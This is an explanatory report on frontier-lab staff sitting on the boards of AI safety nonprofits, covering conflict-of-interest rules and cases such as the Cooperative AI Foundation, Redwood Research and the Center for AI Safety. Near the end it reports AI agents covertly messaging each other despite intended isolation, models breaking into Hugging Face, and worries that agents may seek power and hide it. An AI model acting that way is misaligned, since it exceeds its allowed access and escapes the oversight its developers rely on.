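# Industry Ties on the Boards of AI Safety Nonprofits and Research Independence

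## What a nonprofit's board does and what counts as an industry tie

Safety nonprofits are charities and similar bodies that research the risks of artificial intelligence (AI), test AI models for dangerous behaviour, fund such work or campaign for laws on AI. Some have had senior staff from frontier labs on their governing boards. Frontier labs are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that develop the most capable AI models.

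A lab's head of research who sits on a nonprofit's board could make the nonprofit's research better or worse. For example, the nonprofit's staff might be about to publish tests in which the lab's newest model behaves worse than the lab had announced. The board member knows how the lab trains its models and can call the people who decide which outsiders may examine them. But the board member also draws a salary from the lab, probably owns shares in it, and has to keep working with its other managers.

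A nonprofit has a board tie to an industry when someone on its governing board works for a company in that industry, recently worked for one, or owns part of one. How much the tie matters depends on what a board can do.

### What a board controls

A charity's board is the group of people legally responsible for it. In England and Wales the law calls them trustees, and they almost always serve unpaid. A board's clearest power is over the chief executive. According to the *Guide for Board Members of Charitable Organizations* (2022) from the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, the entire board makes the final decision on hiring chief executives, sets their salary, and can dismiss them. The *Guide for Board Members* from the Maine Attorney General's Office has the same rule on hiring.

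The board also controls the charity's money and strategy. It approves the yearly budget, and the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office expects it to have a system for turning down gifts whose restrictions conflict with the charity's values or the public good. The Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, tells trustees in *The essential trustee* to decide together what the charity will do and how it will get its funds. In a safety nonprofit, these powers determine whether the organisation has a team that tests models, who runs it, and whether a lab may pay for it.

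Board members also have a right to information about the charity. In Maine, any board member may inspect all its books and records on five business days' notice. A lab employee on the board could therefore learn which models the staff plan to test and who is paying. The Charity Commission's *Conflicts of interest* forbids trustees to use what they learn in confidence to benefit another organisation, but the lab employee would still know it.

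Votes are a small part of how boards work. A lone lab employee on a board of seven has one vote and cannot dismiss anybody, but the Charity Commission warns that the mere presence of a trustee with a conflict can inhibit free discussion among the others. A chief executive whose job and salary depend on the board also has a reason to consider what its members will object to, well before a vote.

Boards mostly cannot control individual papers, at least where an organisation has written rules to prevent it. *Research independence and integrity policies*, from the Washington think tank Brookings, gives scholars the final say on method, analysis, conclusions and presentation, while the trustees look after the institution. The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a US research organisation, gives its directors more say. Its president must notify every director before a book is published,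 then wait 45 days. Any director may object, but only on the ground that the manuscript contains policy recommendations, which the NBER does not make. A dispute goes to a committee of the board and can add another 30 days. A director from industry could therefore delay a book over a recommendation, but not over an unwelcome finding. Working papers go through a separate internal review instead. A small nonprofit with neither kind of written policy has only custom to stop its board from interfering with a draft.

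Board members also have legal duties of care and loyalty. The duty of care requires the attention that an ordinarily prudent person would give. The duty of loyalty requires them to act in good faith and in what they reasonably believe to be the charity's best interest. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office says members owe these duties to the charitable mission at least as much as to the organisation. The Charity Commission likewise says that trustees appointed by an outside body must act solely for the charity, not as that body's delegates. A lab's employee may therefore serve on a charity's board but may not act as the lab's representative there.

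### Kinds of tie

A board seat held by a current industry employee is the most visible tie, but regulators disagree about whether it counts as one. The Charity Commission treats it as a "conflict of loyalty", which arises when a trustee has a duty to someone else, such as an employer, even if the trustee stands to gain nothing.

The US tax authority, the IRS, uses a narrower test. On Form 990, the yearly return that US charities file, each charity reports how many of its voting board members are "independent", based on money that passes between the member and the charity. Pay as an officer or employee of the charity disqualifies a member, as does a reportable transaction or more than $10,000 in contractor's fees. A donor can pass regardless of how much they give, and so can a lab employee who serves unpaid in their own time, however large their salary from the lab. In one of the IRS's examples,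 a charity pays a law firm $120,000, and a board member who is merely an employee of the firm would still count as independent. The IRS's *Form 990 Part VI* cautions that this meaning differs from others, such as those in state law or a charity's own conflict policy. Maine's law similarly allows no more than 49% of a board to be "financially interested", but the phrase covers only people the charity itself has paid within the past year and their close relatives. A nonprofit's statement that most of its board is independent may therefore reveal nothing about members' ties to the labs.

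A founder who leaves for a lab but keeps a board seat is harder to judge than a lab executive recruited to the board. The founder was committed to the mission before joining the lab, and the staff may trust the founder more than any newcomer. For the same reasons, the founder probably has more influence on the board.

A researcher who leaves a lab but keeps its stock still gains when the company does well. MIT's *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Research Policy* (2025) requires researchers to disclose any stake in a privately held company, but they must disclose a stake in a listed company that merely works in their field only if it exceeds $100,000. The Charity Commission counts a business as connected to a trustee when the trustee or a relative owns at least a fifth of it. Hardly any employee of a large lab would own that much, though the loyalty rule would still apply to anyone who works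 there.

Company grants go to the organisation rather than to individual board members. A funder may also ask for the right to name a board member as part of a grant. *Charity trustee duties*, from the Scottish charity regulator OSCR, uses the term "appointment conflict" for the divided loyalty that can result. A nonprofit can also depend on a company indirectly, through a third party. The usual example is a donor whose wealth is in a lab's shares. The nonprofit's income can then rise and fall with the lab's value even if no lab employee sits on the board.

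Besides money, labs may give nonprofits free compute (the processing power that AI experiments run on) or access to unreleased models, internal data, staff or premises. MIT researchers with a significant financial interest in a company need written approval before accepting a gift in kind from it if it is publicly traded, and cannot accept gifts from it if it is private. Access to an unreleased model is an unusual gift because the nonprofit cannot buy it from anybody else and the lab can withdraw it.

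Rules on family ties differ in which relatives they cover. The Charity Commission counts a trustee's sister as a connected person, while MIT's definition of a researcher's family includes only a spouse or partner and dependent children.

Sometimes a nonprofit's leader also advises a lab or sits on its board. A director of both organisations owes duties to both. The IRS doesn't count competing duties as a conflict of interest unless the person has a material financial interest at stake, so its definition might not cover an unpaid seat at a lab. The NBER's (2023) category of "associational interest" includes an unpaid fiduciary post at another organisation, but only when the NBER has or is negotiating a transaction with that organisation. The interest becomes a conflict only if the audit committee decides it is one. If a safety nonprofit adopted this clause, it would cover a contract with the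 lab but not a critical report about the lab.

### Conflict of interest, bias and capture

These rules differ partly because their writers define a conflict of interest differently. The most careful definition comes from medicine, in the National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, a chapter of a 2009 report by a US Institute of Medicine committee. It defines a conflict of interest as "a set of circumstances that creates a risk" that a secondary interest will unduly influence someone's professional judgment or conduct where a primary interest is at stake. For a safety nonprofit, the primary interest is sound research on AI risk. Secondary interests include money, career advancement, recognition and favours to friends or colleagues, and most of them are legitimate. The committee accepted that policies concentrate on money because it is easier to measure,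 but did not think it more corrupting than the others.

On this definition, the lab employee has a conflict as soon as the charity takes up a question that bears on the lab, even if every vote turns out to be impeccable. The National Academies committee answered two defenses that people in that position often offer, that they would never let their interests sway them and that critics should judge the decision itself. Outsiders can seldom establish a motive, and trying to would be intrusive. Those who depend on a decision often cannot assess it, and those who can may do so too late. Many decisions are also close calls. For example, reasonable people could disagree about whether a nonprofit should spend next year testing models for help with weapons or for skill at persuasion, so nobody could show afterwards that the lab's convenience had decided the vote.

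The committee was less sympathetic to rules against the mere appearance of a conflict, because it thought they would let uninformed people's suspicions count as charges. The Charity Commission, by contrast, includes situations that outsiders could see as a conflict. The British approach seems more practical for an organization that depends on public trust, though it gives hostile journalists more grounds for criticism.

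Conflicts also vary in severity, which the National Academies committee judged by how likely undue influence is and how much harm it could do. Likelihood rises with the value of the secondary interest, the length and closeness of the relationship, and the person's discretion. Harm depends on what is at stake, how far the consequences reach, and how weak the accountability is. A full-time lab employee with a large shareholding rates badly on both the value of the interest and the relationship. Discretion is mixed, because a board has wide powers but its members share them. Accountability is weak, since few people oversee a board. The committee would still let an institution allow a severe conflict, as an exception, if the benefits exceed the risks and safeguards have reduced those risks. Its example was a patent holder who helps design an early trial because nobody else knows the invention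 well enough to use it safely. Supporters of board ties could make much the same argument for lab staff.

Unlike a conflict of interest, bias means that a judgment or set of findings has actually shifted towards the secondary interest, and showing it takes evidence. Capture is broader. It occurs when a body meant to study or check an industry comes to serve that industry's interests, knowingly or not. One slanted paper does not amount to capture. A captured nonprofit might publish nothing false, because its staff have stopped asking questions whose answers would hurt the industry.

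### Research independence and the dispute over ties

Research independence is the freedom to choose questions and methods, draw conclusions, and decide what to publish without the consent of an interested party. An organisation can keep some of these freedoms and lose others.

The board has the most power over which questions researchers study, because it sets the strategy and budget and hires the chief executive. Influence at this stage is also the hardest to detect, since a study that nobody began has no results to compare with others. Methods depend heavily on access, because researchers who can use only the public version of a model have to design their tests around it. Policies like the one at Brookings protect conclusions. Influence on conclusions is the easiest to measure, because researchers can compare industry-funded studies with others on the same subject. Publication can be late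 or fail to happen even when the work is unbiased, and the National Academies committee listed failure to publish on time as a breach of integrity in its own right.

Some people would welcome lab staff on a nonprofit's board because they expect them to bring expertise and access that the nonprofit cannot get otherwise. Others would refuse them because they expect the lab's interests to influence what the nonprofit studies and says. A third group would allow the ties under rules, chiefly disclosure (stating the conflict to colleagues, regulators or readers) and recusal (withdrawing from decisions the conflict affects).

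Much of this disagreement is about facts. One question is whether a nonprofit needs to give industry a board seat to get access. The NBER (2020) observes that researchers' contacts with practitioners can lead to data and new projects, but such contacts give industry much less power than a vote on the budget. If a contract or a law would provide the same access, the best argument for the seat fails. Another question is whether industry ties bias findings, and by how much. Even if grants do, a seat might not have the same effect, since it brings the nonprofit no money. But a seat lasts longer than most grants and comes with a say in who runs the nonprofit.

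The last question is whether rules can correct whatever distortion there is. The Charity Commission advises boards to think carefully before appointing anyone likely to have serious or frequent conflicts. That advice is awkward for a nonprofit that studies only AI labs, because a lab employee on its board who followed the recusal rule would miss a large part of each meeting.

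## Which AI safety nonprofits have had lab staff on their boards

Legal filings are a more reliable record of a nonprofit's past board members than its website, which shows only the current board and may be out of date. British companies, including charities set up as companies, must tell a public registry when each director joins or leaves. American charities list their directors once a year on Form 990, usually without exact dates. Neither filing has to include a director's main employer, so that information must come from biographies and news reports.

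### The Cooperative AI Foundation

The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) is a small British charity that funds research on how AI systems can cooperate with each other and with people. Its "prospective" board, published in 2021 before the charity existed, had five members. Three hold senior posts at AI companies: Dario Amodei is chief executive of Anthropic, Allan Dafoe is Director of Frontier Safety and Governance at Google DeepMind, and Eric Horvitz is chief scientific officer of Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI. The other two were Gillian Hadfield, now a professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Ruairi Donnelly.

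Amodei took the seat and held it for about three years and eight months. Companies House's *Filing history for COOPERATIVE AI FOUNDATION (13485176)* shows that the charity became a company on 30 June 2021 and reported no change of directors up to the end of November 2023. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 31 December 2023* (2023) lists Amodei as a trustee and describes the charity as "still led by our five founding trustees". The foundation's *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 31 December 2024* (2024) records his resignation on 1 March 2025 but gives no reason.

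Most of the board changed over the following months. Hadfield replaced Dafoe as chair in May 2025, though Dafoe stayed on as a trustee. Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, joined the same month. In June Donnelly left and Jesse Clifton joined.

Thore Graepel became a CAIF trustee on 2 October 2025, seven months after another lab employee left the board. *Thore Graepel Joins Board of Trustees* (Norman and Hammond, 2025) introduced him as an author of two papers that launched cooperative AI as a field. He had recently returned to Google DeepMind to lead a team working on the future after artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most mental work as well as people can.

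The Charity Commission's register entry, *Trustees COOPERATIVE AI FOUNDATION*, now lists five trustees: Hadfield, Dafoe, Graepel, Tang and Clifton. Horvitz is no longer a trustee. Endole's company data page, *Cooperative Ai Foundation*, shows that he was still a director about a month after Graepel joined, so he must have left after that. The foundation's own website has continued to list him. In 2024, three of the five trustees worked for AI companies, each a different one. Now two do, both at Google DeepMind.

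Lab employees on CAIF's board can vote on which academics get money to study AI, because the trustees now make the final decision on grants above £50,000. A committee that includes outside advisers first makes a recommendation on each application. In 2023 the two executives who lead the staff could award grants of up to £200,000 themselves, but by the 2024 accounts that limit had fallen to £50,000. The largest payments to universities in 2024 were £276,001 to Michigan, £233,416 to Washington and £169,401 to Harvard. The trustees also set the strategy, appoint the two executives and approve any spending above £200,000.

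The charity also works on regulation that affects its trustees' employers. In 2024 it joined two of the groups drafting the EU's code of practice, which sets out how developers of general-purpose AI models can comply with the AI Act. CAIF wanted the code to cover risks that arise when many AI systems interact, and it reported that later drafts included most of its additions. If anything, these additions gave the labs more to do. The accounts do not record what the trustees thought of this work.

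The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) has some of the usual safeguards. Its trustees are unpaid, and it reported no related-party transactions for 2024, meaning no deals with trustees or businesses they control. The Charity Commission's *Governance COOPERATIVE AI FOUNDATION* lists a policy on trustees' conflicts of interest. But in both years' accounts, the charity said it had no process for inducting or training trustees, and promised one before any new members started.

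CAIF's founding money came from the Center for Emerging Risk Research, a Swiss nonprofit rather than a lab, which pledged $15 million in 2021. CAIF named the donor as Polaris Ventures in its 2023 accounts and now credits the same sum to Macroscopic Ventures. These are probably three names for one funder. CAIF recorded the four-year commitment as £8.95 million from Polaris in one year's accounts and $11.4 million from Macroscopic in the next, which is about the same amount at the exchange rate of the time.

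CAIF depends almost completely on Macroscopic for funding. In 2023, Macroscopic's payment of £1,948,409 made up all of the charity's grant income and 99% of its total income. This is a closer financial tie than the charity has to any lab. Clifton, who became a trustee in June 2025, works for Macroscopic as a grantmaking officer. His position would be an "appointment conflict" in the Scottish regulator's sense if Macroscopic had asked for the seat, but the filings do not show whether it did.

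Lab staff also help CAIF without sitting on its board. Four of the seven advisers on its website work at Google DeepMind or OpenAI, and in 2023 it ran a research contest with Google DeepMind and MIT. Advisers can influence what a charity does but have no vote on its board.

### The Partnership on AI and the Frontier Model Forum

The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that works on responsible uses of AI, gives companies seats on its board by design. It is a "multi-stakeholder" body, meaning that companies that build or use AI govern it together with universities, charities and other groups that study or criticise them. The hope is that companies are more likely to follow guidance they helped write, and that the other members will stop them from writing it to suit themselves.

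The Partnership on AI's *Our Team* lists 17 directors. Seven are listed with companies: Microsoft, Amazon, Apple, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and the bank Capital One. Another seven are listed with other organisations, including the American Civil Liberties Union, the Ford Foundation and the University of Pretoria. The last three, including the chair, Jatin Aythora, have no listed affiliation. Companies therefore hold at least 41% of the seats, and would hold a majority if two of those three also worked for companies.

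Frontier labs hold fewer of the seats. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta clearly count as frontier labs. Microsoft and Amazon also develop models, but much of their AI business is selling computing power and other companies' models. Frontier labs therefore have three to five of the 17 directors, depending on whether Microsoft and Amazon are counted. Brittany Smith of OpenAI chairs the development committee, and "development" is the usual American term for fundraising. The treasurer, Angela Kane, comes from a disarmament centre in Vienna.

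The ties are easy to see because the organisation lists most directors' employers beside their names. The arrangement has not satisfied every member, and the digital rights group Access Now left in 2020.

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 as an industry body for work on AI safety. Its member companies govern it openly, and it does not try to balance them with outsiders, so readers of its reports know they are getting the industry's view. Readers of charity-funded research are less likely to know where the charity's trustees work, even when that information is public.

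### Redwood Research

Redwood Research, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, develops techniques for controlling powerful AI systems that might act against human interests. In October 2021, its first year, its board consisted of chief executive Nate Thomas, Paul Christiano and Holden Karnofsky. Tax filings collected in ProPublica's *Redwood Research Group Inc* list Christiano as unpaid secretary and Karnofsky as unpaid treasurer in 2021 and 2022. Christiano remained a director until June 2023 and Karnofsky until November 2023.

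Christiano had earlier run a team at OpenAI that worked on making language models do what people intend. While on Redwood's board, he no longer worked at OpenAI and led another nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center. He has since joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation.

While on Redwood's board, Karnofsky helped run Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker and Redwood's main funder. He now works at Anthropic on its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules on what safeguards its models need as they become more capable. He probably did not work for Anthropic while on Redwood's board. The Berkman Klein Center's *Holden Karnofsky* gives no dates for his jobs, but it places a period as a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace between Open Philanthropy and Anthropic.

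Karnofsky's clearest conflict of interest at Redwood came from his role as a funder. Open Philanthropy had to judge whether Redwood deserved more money, and Karnofsky, one of Open Philanthropy's leaders, was partly responsible for how Redwood had spent the last grant. He and Christiano also governed the Alignment Research Center together. The center's 2022 filing, republished by the data site Siviq, lists Christiano as president and Karnofsky as secretary and treasurer. Karnofsky had therefore helped govern two safety nonprofits before he joined Anthropic.

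Only Thomas remains from Redwood's board at that time. He now chairs the board and, according to Redwood Research's *Nate Thomas*, runs a separate AI safety research centre called Constellation. The other directors at the end of 2024 were Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive, and Ammon Bartram. In the 2024 filing, also on Siviq, Redwood counted two of its three voting directors as independent. It used the IRS's narrow definition of independence, which would not rule out a lab employee.

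According to the same filing, a Redwood director or officer with a financial interest in a contract must disclose that interest, and a majority of the directors and officers without such an interest must approve the contract. Redwood paid OpenAI $150,018 in 2024 for access to its models, so the rule would have applied to that purchase if a director had owned OpenAI shares. The rule covers only contracts and transactions, so a director with OpenAI shares could still have voted on whether Redwood should study the dangers of OpenAI's models.

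### The Center for AI Safety

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) is a San Francisco research and advocacy nonprofit whose known industry ties involve its executives. Its founder and executive director, Dan Hendrycks, has advised Elon Musk's AI company xAI since 2023. He told Time (*Dan Hendrycks*) that he took a salary of $1 a year and no equity to avoid conflicts of interest. The Singapore Conference on AI's *Dan HENDRYCKS* described the role in the same terms in April 2025.

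He also became an adviser to Scale AI, which labels the data that other companies use to train their models. *Elon Musk's xAI safety whisperer just became an advisor to Scale AI* (Goldman, 2024) reported that he earned $12 a year and again had no equity.

Terms like these remove nearly all of the financial interest, but an adviser may still feel loyal to colleagues at the company or want to keep a position that gives him influence there. The National Academies committee counted both kinds of motive as secondary interests. Even so, an unpaid adviser has much less to lose by criticising a lab than an employee with a large shareholding.

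Hendrycks's stake in a third company, Gray Swan, caused more trouble. Gray Swan, which sells products that make AI systems more secure, launched publicly in July 2024. At the time, CAIS was one of three sponsors of SB 1047, a California bill that would have set safety rules for the developers of the most advanced models, and Hendrycks had played a large part in drafting it. Three days after the launch, Pirate Wires (2024) reported that he was a co-founder of Gray Swan. It argued that the company seemed well placed to supply the auditing data the bill would require, so he might profit from a law he had helped write.

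Gray Swan (2024) answered six days later. It said that it took no position on the bill, would not become a compliance auditor, and did not design its products to meet the bill's auditing requirements. But it said Hendrycks would give up his entire stake "to avoid even the appearance of a financial conflict" and stay on as an unpaid adviser. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, which is sympathetic to the bill's supporters, valued the equity he gave up at about $20 million and blamed "trolls" for the accusation. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

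The critics had a point even if Gray Swan's statement was sincere, because a young company can change its business plan, and a law that requires audits creates customers for anyone able to help with them. That possibility was enough for a conflict of interest under the National Academies' definition, whatever Hendrycks's motives were. People usually worry that someone at a safety nonprofit will have a stake in a lab, and therefore a reason to want looser rules for labs. A stake in an auditing business would instead give its owner a reason to want stricter rules. Gray Swan's interests were more mixed, because it also hoped to sell its products to AI developers.

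In June 2026 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) named Devin Kim, a former xAI employee, as its president. According to its announcement, *CAIS Names Former xAI Leader Devin Kim President* (2026), Kim joined xAI early and led work there on research infrastructure and on tools for post-training, the stage that shapes a model's behavior after it has learned from its main body of data. Before that he was an engineer at Scale AI. Both companies are among the three that CAIS's director has advised.

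The presidency is a new post, and Kim's duties include leading the organisation's research mission and strategy. That probably gives him more say over daily research than an ordinary board member. CAIS did not say in the announcement whether he had kept any shares in xAI.

### How common current-employee seats are

Current lab employees sit on the boards of at least three nonprofits that work on AI safety or governance: CAIF, the Partnership on AI, and the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation that began at the University of Oxford. Dafoe was GovAI's founding director and remains on its board while working for Google DeepMind, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Allan Dafoe*. Redwood's early board included a former lab employee and a future one.

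These cases cannot show how common lab employees are on the boards of safety nonprofits in general. They are probably less common than these cases suggest, since people discuss these organisations partly because of their ties. The seats have also gone to a small group of people. Dafoe holds two, and Graepel served on the Partnership on AI's board before he joined CAIF's. Google DeepMind has employees on all three boards. Since Amodei's resignation, neither CAIF nor the Partnership on AI has listed a director from Anthropic.

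A nonprofit can also have close dealings with labs that don't show up in a list of its directors. METR, which tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities, takes no funding from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier labs. But it has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon on risk assessments, and these companies have given it access to models and free use of them. METR promises to disclose, in its reports on those companies, any conflict of interest it cannot remove.

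The table lists the ties of named people. For the Partnership on AI, it lists only directors from companies that develop leading models, including Microsoft and Amazon.

| Organisation | Person | Company role | Dates | Type of tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative AI Foundation | Dario Amodei | Chief executive, Anthropic | 2021 to March 2025 | Board seat, lab employee at the time |
| Cooperative AI Foundation | Allan Dafoe | Director of Frontier Safety and Governance, Google DeepMind | Since June 2021; chair until May 2025 | Board seat, current lab employee |
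| Cooperative AI Foundation | Eric Horvitz | Chief scientific officer, Microsoft | 2021 to late 2025 or after | Board seat, company employee at the time |
| Cooperative AI Foundation | Thore Graepel | Distinguished research scientist, Google DeepMind | Since October 2025 | Board seat, current lab employee |
| GovAI | Allan Dafoe | As above | Current | Board seat, current lab employee |
| Partnership on AI | Natasha Crampton, Sara Duffer, Helen King, Rob Sherman, Brittany Smith | Microsoft, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI respectively | Current | Board seats, company employees by design |
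| Redwood Research | Paul Christiano | Formerly at OpenAI | 2021 to June 2023 | Board seat, former lab employee |
| Redwood Research | Holden Karnofsky | Later joined Anthropic | 2021 to November 2023 | Board seat before the lab job |
| Center for AI Safety | Dan Hendrycks | Adviser to xAI, $1 a year, no equity | Since 2023 | Nonprofit's director advises a lab |
| Center for AI Safety | Dan Hendrycks | Adviser to Scale AI, $12 a year, no equity | Since 2024 | Nonprofit's director advises a supplier to labs |
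| Center for AI Safety | Dan Hendrycks | Shareholder in Gray Swan, then unpaid adviser | Gave up shares in July 2024 | Stake in an AI security company |
| Center for AI Safety | Devin Kim | Formerly at xAI | President since June 2026 | Executive post, former lab employee |

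## The case for having lab leaders on the board

CAIF and GovAI both chose people from Google DeepMind for their boards, though they could have chosen only academics. Nonprofits usually explain such appointments with a line or two about the person's record. The full argument for them depends on what a lab employee can do for a nonprofit that an outsider cannot.

### Knowing what is coming

A nonprofit that starts a two-year project has to guess what AI models will be able to do when it finishes. Lab staff have to guess less because they work with models months before the public sees them. According to Not For Private Gain's *sept 2026 update* (2026), a review by critics of OpenAI's corporate restructuring, a team at OpenAI noticed in May 2026 that AI agents on separate tasks were leaving each other messages on an improvised board, though OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated. On July 21,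 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Some OpenAI employees had therefore seen early signs of the problem about two months before the public heard of it. CAIF clearly could have used that knowledge in May.

After OpenAI fired them in October 2026, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote to the company's oversight bodies that safety staff at labs "see risks before anyone else" and rely on outside experts to work out what to do about them. Their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, defends collaboration in general, which doesn't require a board seat. But a board member also knows the nonprofit's plans. If the staff were about to spend a year on a problem a lab had already solved, a friend at the lab might never hear about it, but a lab leader on the board would see the project in the budget and could object before the money was spent.

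Board members who work at labs are often not allowed to reveal what their lab has found. They can still hint at it by asking why the staff rank one question above another, though the rest of the board has to take such hints partly on trust. They also have to understand what they have seen. The OpenAI team that spotted the messages in May, for example, did not grasp their significance.

If this argument is right, nonprofits with lab staff on their boards should have started work on new dangers earlier than similar nonprofits without them. Grants and papers are dated, so someone could check which nonprofits first funded work on, for example, agents that coordinate without permission.

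### A small field and its founders

Many of the people who know AI safety best have worked at a lab. Before joining OpenAI, Tomek Korbak worked at Anthropic, Jasmine Wang led a team at the UK's AI Security Institute, and Mikita Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research, a group outside the labs that studies misaligned AI. GovAI's listed affiliates include Joslyn Barnhart, a senior research scientist at Google DeepMind, and Jade Leung, who helped found and lead GovAI, has worked for OpenAI, and is now chief technology officer at the UK institute.

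In a field this small, a rule against lab ties could exclude much of the available expertise. CAIF's trustees have to judge grant applications in cooperative AI. Norman and Hammond cite Thore Graepel's founding papers on the subject and his many publications on multi-agent learning, in which several AI systems learn while they interact. Probably only a few people have a comparable record, and some of them work at labs too.

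The strength of this argument depends on how broad the ban is. A ban on anyone who had ever worked at a lab would exclude Leung, but a ban on current employees would not. The narrower ban would also have let Paul Christiano serve on Redwood's board, since he had already left OpenAI. A nonprofit could find out whom it could still recruit under the narrower ban by advertising a seat on those terms and seeing who applies.

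Founders who move to labs have a further claim to a board seat because they know why the organisation exists. They remember which projects it turned down and what it promised its first funders. A new chief executive can read the mission statement but may not know how the founders meant it to apply in hard cases.

GovAI restructured after its founder took a job at an AI lab. It began in 2018 inside Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. *The Centre for the Governance of AI is becoming a nonprofit* explains that DeepMind then offered a senior role to Allan Dafoe, GovAI's director, and the university would not let him hold both posts. GovAI left Oxford and became an independent nonprofit. Ben Garfinkel became director, with the final say on most decisions, while Dafoe chaired an advisory board. GovAI's *conflict of interest* statement from that period said that the organisation was committed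 to following the board's recommendations, although they were not yet binding, and that dual roles like Dafoe's "warrant careful attention".

That arrangement kept the founder's knowledge available without giving him formal control. It also suggests that founders can pass on much of what they know as advisers, so supporters need a further reason to give founders a vote. They could compare nonprofits whose founders left completely with those that kept a founder on the board. If the first group drifted from their missions more often, the seat would probably be worth having.

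### Access and resource dependence theory

Lab employees may also help a nonprofit get access to their lab's models, data and staff. Resource dependence theory, which Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik set out in their 1978 book *The External Control of Organizations*, explains why an organisation might offer a board seat in return.

Resource dependence theory starts from an account of power that the sociologist Richard Emerson published in 1962. A has power over B when A controls something that B values and cannot get elsewhere. Davis and Cobb (2009), in *Resource Dependence Theory*, summarise the theory as advice to managers: choose the least constraining arrangement that reduces the dependence. The least constraining option is to find another supplier. An organisation can also grow, join an association, or form an alliance with the body that controls the resource. Inviting a representative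 of that body onto the board is riskier, and Davis and Cobb describe it as "trading sovereignty for support". A merger is the most constraining option.

A safety nonprofit often can't reduce its dependence on a lab by finding another supplier, because nobody else can provide that lab's unreleased model. Merging with the lab would end the nonprofit's independence, which leaves an agreement with the lab or a board seat. Pfeffer and Salancik expected a seat to work because it gives the outside organisation a stake in the survival of the one whose board it joins. A lab executive who has spent two years on a nonprofit's board knows its staff and would be embarrassed if it failed. When the staff ask to test a new model, the executive can assure the lab's managers that they keep secrets. The managers may worry mainly about leaks, and they will probably trust a colleague more than a stranger.

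According to EBSCO's *Resource dependence theory (RDT)*, Pfeffer and Salancik thought that an organisation that needs a lot from outside works best with many outsiders on its board, chosen to match those needs. By this logic, a nonprofit that tests models should recruit board members from labs, and one that lobbies for laws should recruit former legislators.

The evidence for the theory is weaker than its influence suggests. Davis and Cobb point out that the early studies compared whole industries. They found that industries that depended on each other shared more directors, but this does not show that any single company gained support by offering a seat. The studies even reported ties between competitors' boards, which US law had banned since 1914. Davis and Cobb think the researchers had probably grouped very different businesses, such as drug makers and paint makers, and counted them as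 rivals.

Companies also seem to have lost interest in sharing directors. By the 1990s, major buyers and suppliers rarely did so. Executives tended to think that offering a supplier a board seat to win it over was a bad idea, because directors have a legal duty of loyalty. A lab employee on a charity's board has the same duty.

Some evidence comes from a study of nonprofit health care organisations, *Fitting in as an outsider*, which found that the make-up of their outside boards affected their access to external resources. But the resource was revenue, and outside board members are a much broader group than employees of a company that the nonprofit researches.

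Better evidence would come from a lab that refused a nonprofit access to a model, then granted it after one of the lab's employees joined the nonprofit's board. Researchers would also need to compare that nonprofit with others that have no lab employee on the board, since labs sometimes give access by agreement, as OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* shows. The argument also fits METR better than CAIF or GovAI, which probably need unreleased models less.

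### Getting labs to use the research

Research on making models safer does little good until somebody who trains models uses it. A lab employee on the board can warn the staff at the start of a project that a technique would slow training too much for any lab to adopt. When the project has results, the board member can take them to the right team at the lab and argue for them as a colleague who knows the team's deadlines.

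The best evidence that people bring ideas into labs concerns chain-of-thought monitorability, or how well humans can oversee a model by reading the reasoning it writes before answering. Before joining OpenAI, Korbak, Wang and Balesni started a position paper on the subject with people from across the industry. Korbak and Balesni then worked on it inside the company, and Balesni also sought commitments from several labs to preserve monitorability. OpenAI's chief scientist has since said publicly that he wants to prevent a race towards models that nobody can monitor. These efforts drew attention to the problem and perhaps slowed the decline, but Korbak and colleagues write that the monitorability of frontier models is still getting worse.

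Joe Carlsmith took a similar route. After nearly seven years at Open Philanthropy, where he wrote about AI systems that might seek power or deceive their developers, he moved to Anthropic. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) says his new job is to help design the character and constitution of Claude, the company's AI model. He and the three OpenAI researchers influenced labs as full-time employees. A lab executive who attends a nonprofit's board meetings a few times a year might bring much less safety thinking back to the lab.

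To show that giving lab leaders board seats speeds up adoption, researchers would have to compare how long labs take to use research from nonprofits with and without lab leaders on their boards. Even a clear difference might not be due to the board seats, because lab leaders may join the boards of nonprofits whose work their labs already admire.

### Paul Christiano and the OpenAI Foundation

The fullest recent argument for taking part in board decisions concerns the reverse tie, where the founder of a safety nonprofit joined the board that controls a lab. On 9 September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Christiano to its board and to its Safety and Security Committee. The foundation is a charity that controls OpenAI's for-profit company, OpenAI Group PBC. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* reported that he had joined both boards, but the OpenAI Foundation made him only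 a non-voting observer on the company's board. He also kept his nonprofit role, and Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, introduced him in November as head of the Alignment Research Center.

In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) based his decision on how soon he thought disaster could come. OpenAI had predicted that AI might be able to fully automate AI research within 18 months, and he thought it could take from several months to several years. Better algorithms would produce more and better automated researchers, which would improve the algorithms again. The field could make more algorithmic progress in six months than in the previous decade. Labs also train AI agents to get as much reward as they can, which could lead the agents to seek power and hide what they have done. He put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next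 year and 15% over three years, and described these numbers as rough statements of belief.

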